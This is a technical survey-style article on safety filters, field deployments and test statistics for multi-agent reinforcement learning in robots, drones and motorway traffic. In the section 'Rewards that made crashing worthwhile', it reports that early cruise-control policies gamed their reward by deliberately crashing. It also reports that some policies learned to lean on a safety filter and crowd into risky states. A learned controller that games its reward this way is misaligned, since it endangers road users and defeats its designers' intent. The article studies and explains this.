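and then requires dζ/dt ≥ −α₂ζ. With both rates at 1 and a closing speed of c, the robots must together brake at 2c − h or harder. At 6 m and 5 m/s this is 5 m/s², more than twice what the loaded robots can manage. The formula is correct, but no available action satisfies it.

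A usable function has to include the brakes. The rule by Wang, Ames and Egerstedt in the aisle example does so by subtracting the braking distance:

h = gap − 1 − c²/2A,

where A is the robots' combined braking. With A at 2 m/s², this allows a closing speed of at most 4.5 m/s at a gap of 6 m, and the robots can stop in time.

### Standing still in the aisle

For the two robots that can change speed instantly, the filter lets h shrink at a rate of h per second as long as both policies command forward motion. After one second, the gap is 1.37 m and each robot moves at 0.18 m/s. After three seconds, the gap is 1.05 m and each moves at 0.025 m/s. In a narrow aisle, they end up deadlocked face to face.

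The robots deadlock because the filter chooses the safe action nearest to the proposed one. At a gap of 1 m, their speeds toward each other must add up to zero or less. If both robots stop, the squared changes to their proposed speeds add up to 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. If one backs away at 0.3 m/s while the other follows at 0.3 m/s, which is just as safe, the total is 1.1² + 0.5² = 1.46. The filter therefore stops both robots at every step until a proposal changes.

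If the first robot's policy proposes reversing at 0.3 m/s, the same filter lets both robots move. The second robot still proposes 0.8 m/s, so the total is 0.5 m/s too high. The filter subtracts 0.25 m/s from each, so the first robot reverses at 0.55 m/s and the second follows at the same speed. Something other than the filter has to determine which robot gives way, such as a priority rule, a route planner or a policy that has learned to yield.

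In a small finite model, the safety rule itself can forbid deadlock. Adalat and colleagues simulate two trains on a single track and use a certified contract to exclude moves that would leave them stuck. For larger systems, Garg and colleagues list guaranteeing safety and liveness together as an open problem.

### When no action satisfies every constraint

The filter can also run out of safe actions, which is worse than deadlock. This can happen when robots need distance to brake. It never happens when they can all stop instantly, because standing still then satisfies all their constraints at once.

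A filter that checks one pair of robots at a time can find a solution for each pair even when a collision is certain. Suppose robot B stands in an aisle, half a metre behind a broken-down robot C. Robot A approaches B from behind at 3 m/s and is 1.5 m away when it starts to brake at 2 m/s². A needs 2.25 m to stop, so B has to move forward at least 0.75 m, but C blocks it after 0.5 m. The filter still finds a solution for each pair, because B could avoid A by moving forward and C by standing still.

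Aircraft that cannot stop face this problem more often. Choi and colleagues model air taxis that must fly at 30 m/s or more and can slow down at no more than 1 m/s² and turn at no more than 0.1 radians per second. At their normal speed of 57 m/s, their tightest turn has a radius of 570 m. In one simulation, three air taxis start in positions from which any two could avoid each other, but they lose the required separation even though all three try to keep apart. Control engineers call such a position a "leaky corner". Finding these positions without redoing the safety calculation for all the aircraft together is an unsolved problem.

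Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, measured how often a safety filter fails to find a permitted action. Three simulated agents moved to their targets while a central filter adjusted all their actions together. The agents did not collide when they started in safe positions and were not disturbed. The filter failed at least once to find a permitted action in 20.9% of episodes where the agents started in unsafe positions and 56.7% of episodes where they were pushed at random.

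They compared this hard filter with a soft one, which may overstep a limit but pays a heavy penalty for doing so. The table gives average collisions per training episode, calculated from their totals over 8,000 episodes:

| Condition | No filter | Hard filter | Soft filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starts | 21.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Disturbances | 24.4 | 14.0 | 0.5 |

The soft filter did better because it always returned an action. When the hard filter found no solution, it could not correct the policy's proposed action, while the soft filter chose the action that violated the constraints least. A designer who wants hard constraints still needs to specify what the machine does when they cannot all be met.

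### Layered safety for drones and air taxis

Choi and colleagues combine learning and filtering so that agents seldom get into such positions. Their design has three layers:

1. A learned policy steers each aircraft to its waypoints and tries not to have more than one other aircraft nearby.
2. If several do come close, a second component selects the one that poses the most urgent danger.
3. A barrier-function filter adjusts the action to avoid that one.

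The barrier function h comes from a calculation for two aircraft. For each combination of relative position, heading and speeds, a program finds the smallest distance the pair would reach if both did their best to stay apart. h is this distance minus the required separation. The calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor and does not have to be repeated in flight.

"Nearby" is also defined exactly, as within the conflict range. Beyond this range, an aircraft can keep clear of another whatever the other does. The range is 4,600 feet (1.4 km) for a required separation of 2,200 feet (671 m). If an aircraft has only one neighbour within range and the pair is in a safe position, the two can coordinate while other aircraft stay away. This argument applies to one aircraft's surroundings at a time, and its neighbours may still get in one another's way, so the formal guarantee covers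 only pairs.

During training, the policy receives a penalty when two or more neighbours are within the conflict range and approaching. The filter stays off for the first half of training, then turns on with a required separation that grows from zero to the full value. A strict filter from the start would leave the policy little room to explore.

In simulations, policies trained with four small drones were tested with eight. The layered method had no near-collisions in 25 episodes. Near-collisions occurred in 8.8% of recorded samples with a filter that ignored the drones' limited acceleration, and in 9.1% with DG-PPO, a method that learns its barrier function.

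The team also flew three real drones through two shared waypoints. The drones finished in 12.95 seconds, compared with 25.29 seconds when they used a policy trained without the filter. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were using, and that drone had to make another approach. One laptop ran all three policies, and a motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the flights did not test onboard sensors.

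For air taxis, the team simulated routes over the San Francisco Bay Area at a single altitude. In one scenario eight aircraft merged into a corridor, and in the other sixteen flew along two crossing corridors. These are the averages over 25 episodes:

| Scenario | Training | Travel time | Samples with too little separation | Samples with several aircraft in conflict range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | No filter | 676 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
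| Merging | Filter | 618 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging | Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing | No filter | 987 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing | Filter | 781 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing | Filter and penalty | 661 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method was the fastest in both scenarios and lost separation least often, although at the crossing its lead over training without a filter was negligible. Even at its best, it lost separation in 0.021% of samples, or about one in 4,800. Choi and colleagues present the scenarios as emergencies in which central traffic control has failed, and they expect a working control system to do better.

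### Constraint manifolds

A barrier-function filter usually solves a small optimisation problem at every step, which makes training slow. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this optimisation with a direct formula. It also adds a learned planner that, every eight time steps, gives each robot a nearby point to head for. A fixed controller with no learned components then steers the robot towards that point within the constraints.

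The controller turns each constraint into an equation by adding a slack variable μ, the room left before a violation. For the robots in the aisle,

μ = gap − 1, with μ never below zero.

All the combinations of positions and slack that satisfy the equations form a surface called the constraint manifold. Every point on it is safe, so the controller only needs to keep the system on the surface. The controller also slows the change in the slack μ as μ approaches zero, so the robots can never use all of it. If μ can shrink by at most its own size per second, the speed limit is the same as with the barrier function, 1 m/s at a gap of 2 m.

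Each command has three parts. The first cancels motion, such as a neighbour's approach, that would carry the robot off the surface. The second pulls the robot back if small numerical errors have moved it off. The third is the part of the planner's intended motion that runs along the surface. The constraints include a margin for braking distance, much like the rule for the loaded robots. The team estimates that training takes 9.4 hours with this controller and 137 hours with a barrier-function filter.

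Guo and colleagues tested the method in six simulated tasks. They also ran the controller without the learned planner, sending each robot straight towards its goal. An agent counts as safe if it has no violation in the whole run, and as successful if it also reaches its goal.

| Task | Safe: controller alone | Safe: with planner | Successful: controller alone | Successful: with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
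| Cover a set of goals | 97.6% | 99.8% | 49.2% | 87.3% |
| Reach assigned goals | 98.8% | 99.7% | 71.0% | 71.9% |
| Form a line | 96.9% | 99.7% | 48.2% | 85.8% |
| Steer like a car | 97.2% | 98.6% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| Simple drones | 99.6% | 99.8% | 42.9% | 93.7% |
| Realistic drones | 98.6% | 99.9% | 94.9% | 99.2% |

Without the planner, robots often got stuck or took poor routes, as expected from the aisle example. The planner more than doubled the success rate of the simple drones but hardly helped when each robot had an assigned goal. Policies trained with three agents stayed almost perfectly safe with up to 21.

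In theory, no agent should violate the safety constraints, but up to 1.4% did in simulation. The proof assumes continuous time and exact knowledge of neighbours' motion. The simulated controller acts in steps, estimates that motion, and considers only the nearest few neighbours and obstacles.

Another assumption is that the number of constraints at their limit does not exceed the number of directions a robot can control, which is two on a flat floor. A robot hemmed in on three sides can therefore fall outside the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the motors can deliver any action the formula requires. Constraints can still conflict in both cases, and the planner only makes such conflicts less likely.

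### Wrong models and late data

A filter checks proposed actions against its model, so an error in the model makes the safety margin wrong. In the aisle example, robots that need a gap of 5.7 m on a dry floor need 10.2 m on a wet one. A filter that assumes a dry floor would let robots on a wet floor get too close to stop in time, even though it worked as designed.

Late data have a similar effect. Take the two robots at rest 2 m apart, with h = gap − 1 and α = 1 again, but let the filter's measurements be one second old. For the first second, the filter uses a gap of 2 m and permits a closing speed of 1 m/s. The robots are still closing at that speed when they reach the 1 m limit, and they are only 0.5 m apart by the time the filter stops them. In this example, any delay longer than 1/e seconds (about 0.37 s) causes the robots to cross the limit. A higher α shortens the tolerable delay because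 it lets the robots approach faster.

Engineers can allow for known errors by assuming weaker brakes, widening the required gap or assuming the data is as old as they expect it to get. Each allowance makes the robots slower, and none covers a person the sensors fail to detect.

### Policies that come to rely on the filter

If a filter corrects every dangerous action that a policy proposes during training, without giving the policy any training signal, the policy does not learn to stop proposing them. It then stays safe only while the filter works, and it may steer into crowded places where the filter cannot find a safe action.

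The air taxi results suggest that policies can learn to rely on the filter. Policies trained with the filter but without the penalty had several aircraft within the conflict range about twice as often as policies trained without a filter. They also lost separation at the crossing more than twice as often. Adding the penalty reversed most of these increases. In the drone simulations, however, training with the filter alone reduced crowding from 8.7% of samples to 5.3%, so reliance is a risk to test for rather than a certainty.

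Training without the filter and adding it afterwards has its own drawback, as the drone that missed its waypoint shows. Xiao and colleagues keep the shield on during training and reduce the reward whenever it replaces an action, which encourages the policy to propose safe actions itself. It is also useful to record the number of corrections during operation, since a sudden rise may be the only sign that a policy has got worse while the filter hides the effects.

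Even a filter that never fails can make a fleet less useful. In the car-like task of Guo and colleagues, adding the controller to robots that drove straight for their goals raised the share that stayed safe from 61% to 97%, but lowered the share that arrived safely from 59% to 55%. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues conclude that their filters did not make it harder for agents to reach their targets. But in their results for unsafe starts, the average reward was lower with the soft filter (−136) than without any filter (−94).

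### Checking the filter instead of the network

The main argument for a filter is that engineers can verify it far more easily than a neural network. A program can check every state of a small shield. The barrier function for two air taxis depends on five numbers: two for relative position, one for relative heading and two for speed. Even the small policy networks that Adalat and colleagues trained, with two layers of 64 units, have 4,096 weights between those layers alone. No single weight has a meaning that an engineer could check.

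The proof also holds when the policy changes. An operator can retrain it every week for new orders or a new floor plan without verifying the filter again, as long as the machines and the safety rule stay the same.

Garg and colleagues' survey compares four families of methods. They credit only filters, all of which they call shielding, with safety guarantees in both theory and practice. Constrained reinforcement learning has guarantees only in theory, but unlike filters, it does not require a known model of how the machines move.

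This requirement is reasonable for warehouse robots, whose brakes and sensors an engineer can measure, but harder to meet for a crowd of pedestrians. Verifying the filter does not verify the whole system. Someone still has to run ordinary engineering tests, with results in metres and seconds, on the brakes, the age of the data and the behaviour of three or more robots close together.

Barrier functions that are themselves neural networks can handle machines for which nobody has a good model, but they lose much of the advantage because their guarantees depend on how well training went. DG-PPO had near-collisions in 0.04% of samples with four drones, the number it was trained with, and in 9.1% with eight drones in a different layout.

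## A field deployment: 100 cars with learned cruise control

In November 2022, 100 cars with learned cruise control joined the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The CIRCLES consortium, a group of four American universities, ran the five-day test with the carmaker Nissan and Tennessee's transport department, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. The consortium wanted to save fuel for everyone on the road by making a few cars drive more smoothly. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chose each car's cruise-control settings, the factory-fitted system braked, and a human driver steered.

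### Stop-and-go waves

Dense traffic can stop and start again with no accident or junction ahead. One driver brakes slightly, and the next reacts late and has to brake a little harder. If each slowdown is 10% larger than the one in front, a dip of 1 m/s grows to nearly 10 m/s after 24 cars. This wave of braking travels backwards through the traffic, and every car in it burns fuel to regain speed it may soon lose again.

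One car can be enough to stop this. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes an experiment with 21 cars on a circular road, where a stable wave formed after about 90 seconds. The wave soon disappeared when one car's automatic speed control came on, and returned when a human took over again. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) report that a hand-written controller cut fuel use by 20–40% in a similar experiment.

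The controlled car needs a larger gap. Suppose the car in front slows from 15 to 10 m/s for six seconds, which puts it 30 m behind where it would have been. The controlled car can lose the same 30 m by driving at 13 m/s for 15 seconds. The gap shrinks by 18 m and then recovers, so if the controlled car has 18 m to spare, the cars behind it need to slow by only 2 m/s instead of 5. On a motorway, though, other drivers may move into the gap.

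### A simulator built from recorded driving

Lichtle, Vinitsky and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Traffic Smoothing Cruise Controllers Learned from Trajectory Data*, recorded human driving on a 14.5 km stretch of I-24 and replayed it in a simulator. Simulating the whole motorway would have needed thousands of cars and careful calibration. They used 60 westbound recordings, 8.8 hours in all. In the simulator, the car at the front of a single lane replays a recording, the controlled car follows it, and simulated human drivers follow the controlled car. The 2022 version had five of these drivers, and the version for the 100-car test had 24.

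The simulated drivers follow a standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model:

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its preferred speed on an empty road, s its gap to the car ahead and a its maximum acceleration. The desired gap s\* grows with speed and with how fast the car is approaching the car ahead. With the settings Jang and colleagues used, a driver at 15 m/s settles about 21 m behind a car at the same speed. If that car suddenly slows by 2 m/s, the driver brakes at about 1.4 m/s².

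The recordings make the waves realistic, but cars in a single lane cannot overtake. Jang and colleagues later added a lane-change model to test how well their controllers handled cars cutting in.

The researchers trained one controlled car at a time, then gave every car its own copy of the finished policy. The cars did not communicate with one another. A central server, the speed planner, sent them target speeds based on traffic data that were about three minutes old and averaged over road segments of 500–800 m.

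With 4% of cars controlled, about 24 human drivers separate one controlled car from the next, so it is reasonable to treat other controlled cars as ordinary traffic. This also avoids the problem of agents changing as they learn. But training in a single lane doesn't cover situations such as two controlled cars side by side holding up everyone behind them. Although the test put many learned agents on one road, it did not test multi-agent reinforcement learning.

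### Rewards that made crashing worthwhile

The first version of the controller set the car's acceleration directly. Its reward was

r = −c₀E − c₁a²,

where E is the car's fuel use, a is now its acceleration, and c₀ and c₁ are weights. In simulation, the cars opened large gaps and crashed to avoid further penalties. Every step of driving had a negative reward, and a crash presumably ended the episode. If driving costs 0.1 points per step and 1,000 steps remain, finishing the trip scores −100, while crashing at once scores about zero.

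The second version gave 1 point for every step, minus a penalty when the gap was too small or too large. The crashes continued, and most of the policies made fuel economy worse. Jang and colleagues do not explain why, but the size of the gap penalty may be part of the reason. In the similar reward that Lichtle and colleagues used, the penalty was 2 points, so a step with a forbidden gap scored about −1. A car that could not soon correct its gap would again have scored higher by crashing.

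In the third version, the reward counted the fuel used by the controlled car and the 24 cars behind it. The network also received the recent speeds of the car in front, and training took account of effects further in the future. The crashes stopped, and fuel economy across the simulated traffic rose by 20%. Several changes came at once, so it is unclear which stopped the crashes. The policy kept the largest gap it was allowed, so the fourth version added a small penalty for distance. It also added the planner's target speed. The gaps became reasonable, and the improvement in fuel economy rose to 23%.

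Counting other cars' fuel does not always help. In their simulations with five followers, Lichtle and colleagues saved more fuel when they counted only the controlled car's. Designers had to find such effects by trial and error, which is one more reason not to rely on a penalty to prevent collisions.

### The failsafe

In the second, third and fourth versions, the network also received a lower and an upper threshold for the gap, and fixed rules replaced its output outside that range. The car accelerated if the gap was above the upper threshold, and a failsafe made it brake at 3 m/s² if the gap was below the lower one.

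Dividing the gap by the closing speed, as TCAS does for aircraft, is useless when both cars travel at the same speed, because the result is infinite even at a gap of one metre. The team therefore exaggerated the controlled car's speed v:

cautious closing speed = v(1 + 4/30) + 1 − speed of the car in front

The failsafe triggered when the gap divided by the cautious closing speed was 6 seconds or less. With both cars at 30 m/s, the cautious closing speed is 34 + 1 − 30 = 5 m/s, so the controlled car brakes at any gap up to 6 × 5 = 30 m, which it covers in one second.

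Whether 30 m is enough depends on how hard the car in front brakes. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the controlled car needs 150 m to stop when braking at 3 m/s². If the car in front brakes at up to 3.75 m/s², it travels at least 120 m before stopping, and the cars do not collide. If it brakes at 8 m/s², they collide after about 3.5 seconds at a closing speed of 17 m/s, even if the failsafe reacts instantly. Jang and colleagues describe the failsafe as a soft constraint on safety. They used it in simulation, mainly to improve training, and on the road they relied on other protections. The reward also penalised each intervention so that the policy would not depend on the failsafe.

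### What the network could decide on the road

The fifth version, which the team deployed, set only the maximum speed and following gap of the car's adaptive cruise control, and no longer controlled acceleration. The gap could be roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. A small computer in each car passed these settings to the factory system, which measured the distance to the car in front and controlled the braking. Instead of that distance, the network received a signal for whether there was a car within about 80 m.

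This reduced the cars' ability to smooth traffic. At 15 m/s, the three settings correspond to gaps of 18, 22.5 and 30 m, so moving from the shortest to the longest adds only 12 m, less than the 18 m to spare needed in the earlier example. To open a larger gap, the network had to set a lower maximum speed and let the car fall back. The acceleration controller could have let the gap grow to 120 m at 15 m/s.

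In return, the team could use ordinary cars whose braking system the manufacturer had already tested. It could also equip nearly 100 of them, whereas only a few vehicles would have accepted direct acceleration commands. A bad output from the network could not switch off the factory system's response to the car in front.

But cruise control does not stop a car from driving too slowly for the traffic behind it. In simulated free-flowing traffic at 72 mph, one candidate network reduced the average speed to 52 mph with one version of the speed planner and 47 mph with another. The team therefore used that network only below 60 mph and a second one at higher speeds. The combination left free-flowing traffic almost unchanged.

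### Tests and bugs

Lichtle and colleagues had prepared in stages for an earlier road test with four controlled cars. First, a car followed a simulated "ghost" vehicle, so that a faulty controller could not hit a real one. Next, a human driver carried out the controller's instructions and could reject unsafe ones. The controller then drove the car on a fast road with little traffic before the team tested it on I-24.

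For the larger test, the team checked that the network gave the same outputs in the car's software as in the original program. Test drives then exposed problems with the surrounding software. The controller was supposed to work only westbound, where the morning jams form, and it determined a car's direction by comparing successive GPS readings. In standing traffic, small GPS errors made a car appear to be going the wrong way.

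More faults appeared during the test week. On Monday, five cars ran the learned controller while more than 80 used ordinary cruise control. When a car was at a full stop, the learned controller's speed setting jumped to 59 mph. If the setting had directly controlled the car's speed, the car could have hit the one in front. The final software kept the setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the past second, and always between 20 and 73 mph, so a stationary car got a setting of 20 mph.

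Bad weather cancelled Tuesday's main run. On Wednesday, more than 80 cars used the learned controller, but the software misclassified some eastbound locations as westbound, and the speed planner's server was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday the server responded slowly or not at all, because its database query had become too demanding. The team fixed this by storing results for reuse, and on Friday all 100 cars ran the learned controller with no recorded problems.

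The daily log lists no collisions. The server faults could have affected the whole fleet at once, like the loss of contact reported in Wuhan, but here every car still had its factory cruise control and a driver.

### Fuel savings in simulation

Jang and colleagues simulated the deployed controller in three kinds of traffic, with 4% of cars controlled and two versions of the speed planner. These are the average fuel economies in miles per gallon:

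| Simulated traffic | No controlled cars | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 | 46.0 | 49.2 |
| Free flow | 36.9 | 36.8 | 36.8 |

The gain was as high as 30% in the stop-and-go wave but only 3% at the bottleneck. In another simulation, based on recorded congestion on I-24, fuel economy improved by 9.1%. A percentage saving therefore means little without a description of the traffic.

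### What happened on I-24

276 cameras along 4.2 miles of road recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, most of them short fragments. Nobody could measure what the same traffic would have done without the controlled cars. Jang and colleagues also considered comparisons between days unreliable, because traffic varies a lot, and the one day without the main fleet had bad weather.

They instead compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active controlled car, using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday to Friday. Speeds varied less and vehicles used less fuel on average closer behind a controlled car. They also measured the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic on Friday, which was 10.2 for vehicles within 300 m behind a controlled car and 14.4 for those 300–600 m behind. This measure is proportional to the square of the area the data cover, so the area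 was about 16% smaller for the closer group.

These results fit the theory, but they don't establish that the controlled cars caused the difference. The controlled cars were not positioned at random, and vehicles close behind them may have been in different traffic from vehicles further away. Vehicles close behind were also slower on average, and the analysis used fuel consumption at each instant, not per mile. A car that burns 10% less fuel per second at a 10% lower speed uses the same amount of fuel for the trip. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say further analysis could change them.

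Later descriptions make stronger claims. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* states that the experiment demonstrated smoother traffic and lower fuel use with about 5% of the traffic controlled. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post by the Berkeley team, estimates energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. This is the most recent field figure, but the summary does not explain how the team dealt with the missing comparison. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses newer data from the same cameras, recorded over nine weeks in 2024, to study how much smoothing could save, but it does not evaluate the 100 cars.

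A stronger test would switch the controllers on and off at random times on many mornings and compare fuel per mile for all traffic. Five days, one of them lost to weather, were too few for that.

### Learned speed limits on the same road

In March 2024, multi-agent reinforcement learning began setting the speed limits shown on overhead signs on I-24. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment…* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which uses 67 agents along 17 miles of the road. Every 30 seconds, each agent chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph, based on nearby traffic and the limit the next sign ahead is about to show.

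The limit may not drop by more than 10 mph from one sign to the next, which is a coupled constraint. The agents satisfy it by choosing in order, starting with the sign furthest along the road. If that sign will show 30 mph, a mask restricts the agent for the preceding sign to 30 or 40. Further rules keep the limits close to the actual traffic speed and below the legal maximum, and remove isolated jumps such as 30, 60, 50. The traffic centre's software checks the limits again before displaying them.

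Zhang and colleagues report that the policy's choices took effect unchanged up to 98% of the time. This figure excludes signs with a lower legal maximum and counts choices made under the mask as the policy's own. At the same signs in peak hours, the share was 93% westbound and 86.5% eastbound, so the rules overrode the policy more often when traffic was heavy.

The learned system also warned drivers better than the rule-based one it replaced. When traffic ahead was slower than 30 mph, it displayed the 30 mph limit in time in 88.6% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the old system, with about the same rate of false warnings. The success rate would have been 98% if measured with the same roadside radar that supplied the agents' inputs, but the more detailed camera data showed that some warnings came too late or not at all.

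The evidence on crashes is weaker. In the first year of variable limits, there were 15.8 crashes a month at times and places where the system had reduced the limit, down from 18.4 a year earlier at times and places where it would have done so. Other crashes rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. The reported 26% reduction in the crash rate appears to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. Dividing the new-to-old ratio for the first group by the ratio for other crashes gives a reduction of about 24%. More importantly, the learned policy set the limits for less than four of those twelve months, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the older rules in these figures.

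### Other machines outside the simulator

Several hardware experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave a learned policy more direct control, but with far fewer machines. All the systems in this table used reinforcement learning:

| System | What the learned part decides | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cars on I-24 | Cruise-control speed and gap settings | Factory braking and a human driver |
| 67 speed-limit signs on I-24 | The displayed limit | A mask, fixed rules and a final software check |
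| Three drones (Choi and colleagues) | Proposed flight commands | A barrier-function filter |
| Up to seven drones (Def-MARL) | Flight commands | A learned estimate of danger, with a margin |
| Two factory robots (Abdalwhab and colleagues) | Velocity, 20 times a second | A speed cap of 0.5 m/s |

The two systems on a public road had the most agents, and their learned parts could not directly steer or brake any vehicle. Learned policies controlled the drones and factory robots more directly, but in small test areas where researchers could limit who and what came near. These tests can show whether a policy works on real hardware, but they reveal little about how a hundred such machines would behave among people who had not agreed to take part.

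Amazon's DeepFleet, introduced in 2025, is much larger and learns from records instead of by reinforcement learning. Amazon trained this family of models on the recorded movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots to predict what the robots will do next, and expects it to shorten their travel times by about 10%. Such a model can forecast a jam and help other software route robots around it without having the authority to decide when a robot may enter a cell. If Amazon gave it that authority, even a model that is right about 999 moves in 1,000 could send two robots into the same cell on the remaining move.

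## From benchmark scores to evidence of safety

Researchers judge most multi-agent policies by benchmark scores, which are usually averages over a few dozen or a few hundred simulated episodes. An engineer who has to approve a machine needs evidence about rare events, some of which may not occur even once in a million episodes.

### What the common benchmarks measure

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents one of the best-known cooperative benchmarks, a set of 14 battles in a war game. Each unit of a small army has its own agent and sees only its surroundings. The researchers paused training every 10,000 steps to run 32 test battles against the game's built-in opponent and recorded the percentage won. They repeated the training five times and reported the median.

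The standard reward gives points for damaging enemy units, destroying them and winning. It subtracts nothing for the team's own losses, and a win with one survivor out of ten counts the same toward the win rate as a win with no losses. Ignoring losses is reasonable in a war game but not in a warehouse, where nine lost units would be nine wrecked robots.

Particle tasks are simpler. In Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, three agents, drawn as discs on a plane, have to cover three landmarks without colliding. The shared reward falls as the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent grows, and an agent loses 1 point for each collision. If the distance and collision terms have equal weight, one collision lowers the reward as much as having the nearest agent one unit away from a landmark for one step.

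*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) compares algorithms on this task and others by their average return over 100 test episodes. In one of the others, a simulated warehouse called RWARE, the program lets only one robot move if two try to enter the same cell, so a policy can earn a high score without having learned to avoid collisions.

Safety benchmarks record cost as well as reward. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which Gu and colleagues built for their 2021 experiments, reports the average cost per episode. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added a larger collection of tasks. In several of the multi-agent ones, the agents again share one robot's body and have to keep its speed below a threshold. In the single-agent version, according to *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), each step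 above the threshold adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 25 per episode. A policy can therefore exceed the threshold in 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode and still count as safe.

Results from one safety benchmark do not always carry over to another. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, the costs of both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian fell to about zero. When Ji and colleagues tested both algorithms on seven speed-limit tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian met the limit in all seven, but MACPO exceeded it in four, by 3% to 30%.

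Some newer work sets a stricter standard. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a study of single robots, sets the cost limit to zero and reports the probability of a safe episode alongside the averages. But a method needs a safety probability of only 50% to be eligible for the best reward score.

Averages like these are useful for comparing algorithms, because they change gradually as a policy improves and anyone can repeat the test. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a method may look strong because of a particular map, number of agents or random seed. A further problem for safety is that the simulator resets for the next episode after a crash, so the crash counts only as one more number in the average.

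### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a policy completes n independent trials without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 clean episodes, the violation rate may still be as high as 0.3%. If each episode corresponds to one trip, a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day could have up to 300 violations a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 episodes cannot establish that. The policy would need 300,000 clean episodes to bring the bound down to one violation a day.

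The bound rises to about 4.7/n if one violation occurs during the test and to about 6.3/n if two occur. Engineers who fix the fault and continue the count as if no violation had occurred overstate their evidence, because the repaired system is a new one. It may well be safer, but supporting that claim requires new trials or an argument about exactly what the repair changed.

Choosing among policies causes a similar problem. Suppose a team trains 100 policies, each of which violates a constraint in 0.5% of episodes, and tests each for 1,000 episodes. Each policy has only a 0.7% chance of completing its test without a violation, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 49%. If the team picks that policy and applies the rule of three to the same test, it gets an upper bound of 0.3% on the violation rate, which is below the true rate of 0.5%. A second test with new episodes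 would probably expose the mistake, because the policy violates the constraint in an average of five episodes per 1,000.

### From ten robots to a thousand

A test with a few robots covers even less of what can happen in a large fleet. The number of pairs among N robots is

N(N − 1)/2,

which is 45 for 10 robots and 499,500 for 1,000. The fleet is 100 times as large, but it has 11,100 times as many pairs. If every pair were equally likely to meet in both fleets, 1,000 robots would have as many encounters in five and a half minutes as ten robots have in 1,000 hours.

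In real fleets, the number of encounters usually grows more slowly than in the formula, because a larger fleet tends to have a larger floor. If the density stays the same, each robot has about as many neighbours as before, and encounters increase in proportion to the number of robots. If the operator adds robots to the same floor, the growth is closer to the formula. A test report should therefore give the density as well as the number of robots.

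The number of groups of three grows even faster, from 120 among 10 robots to about 166 million among 1,000. Ocado had tested collisions between two robots before the Erith fire, but the collision that started the fire involved three. Tests showing that two robots are safe together are therefore weak evidence that a large group is safe. The drone simulations with DG-PPO are consistent with this, since near-collisions became far more common when the number of drones doubled, though the layout also changed.

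### Brakes, messages and the sim-to-real gap

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which the machine will work. Simulated episodes sample only the simulator's conditions. If every simulated robot can brake at 2 m/s² but the real floor allows only 1 m/s², a million failure-free episodes do not show that the robots can stop in time on that floor. Running more episodes reduces the statistical uncertainty but does not correct this error.

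Delays create the same difficulty. Simulated agents often receive and act on each observation instantly. On a real machine, the camera, the network and the motor each add some delay, and in the aisle example a tenth of a second was enough to cause a collision.

Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed their simulation around the limits of the real hardware. They trained three agents in a driving simulator with delayed messages, then ran the policies unchanged on one-tenth-scale cars. Each policy chose manoeuvres such as lane changes, and a control-barrier filter checked them. The team tested the cars in six settings, using two tracks with zero, one or two obstacles on each.

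| Version | Collisions over the six settings | Time on the three-lane track |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and communication | 0 | 34.2–36.1 s |
| Communication, no filter | 12 | 31.8–33.0 s |
| Filter, no communication | 4 | 36.7–38.5 s |

The results support both the filter and the communication, and the four collisions in the last row illustrate why a filter needs good information about other cars. But if each setting was a single run, zero collisions in six runs are compatible with a collision rate of up to 39%. In simulation, the full system had no collisions in 50 test episodes, so its collision rate could still be as high as about 6%, even if the simulator is perfect.

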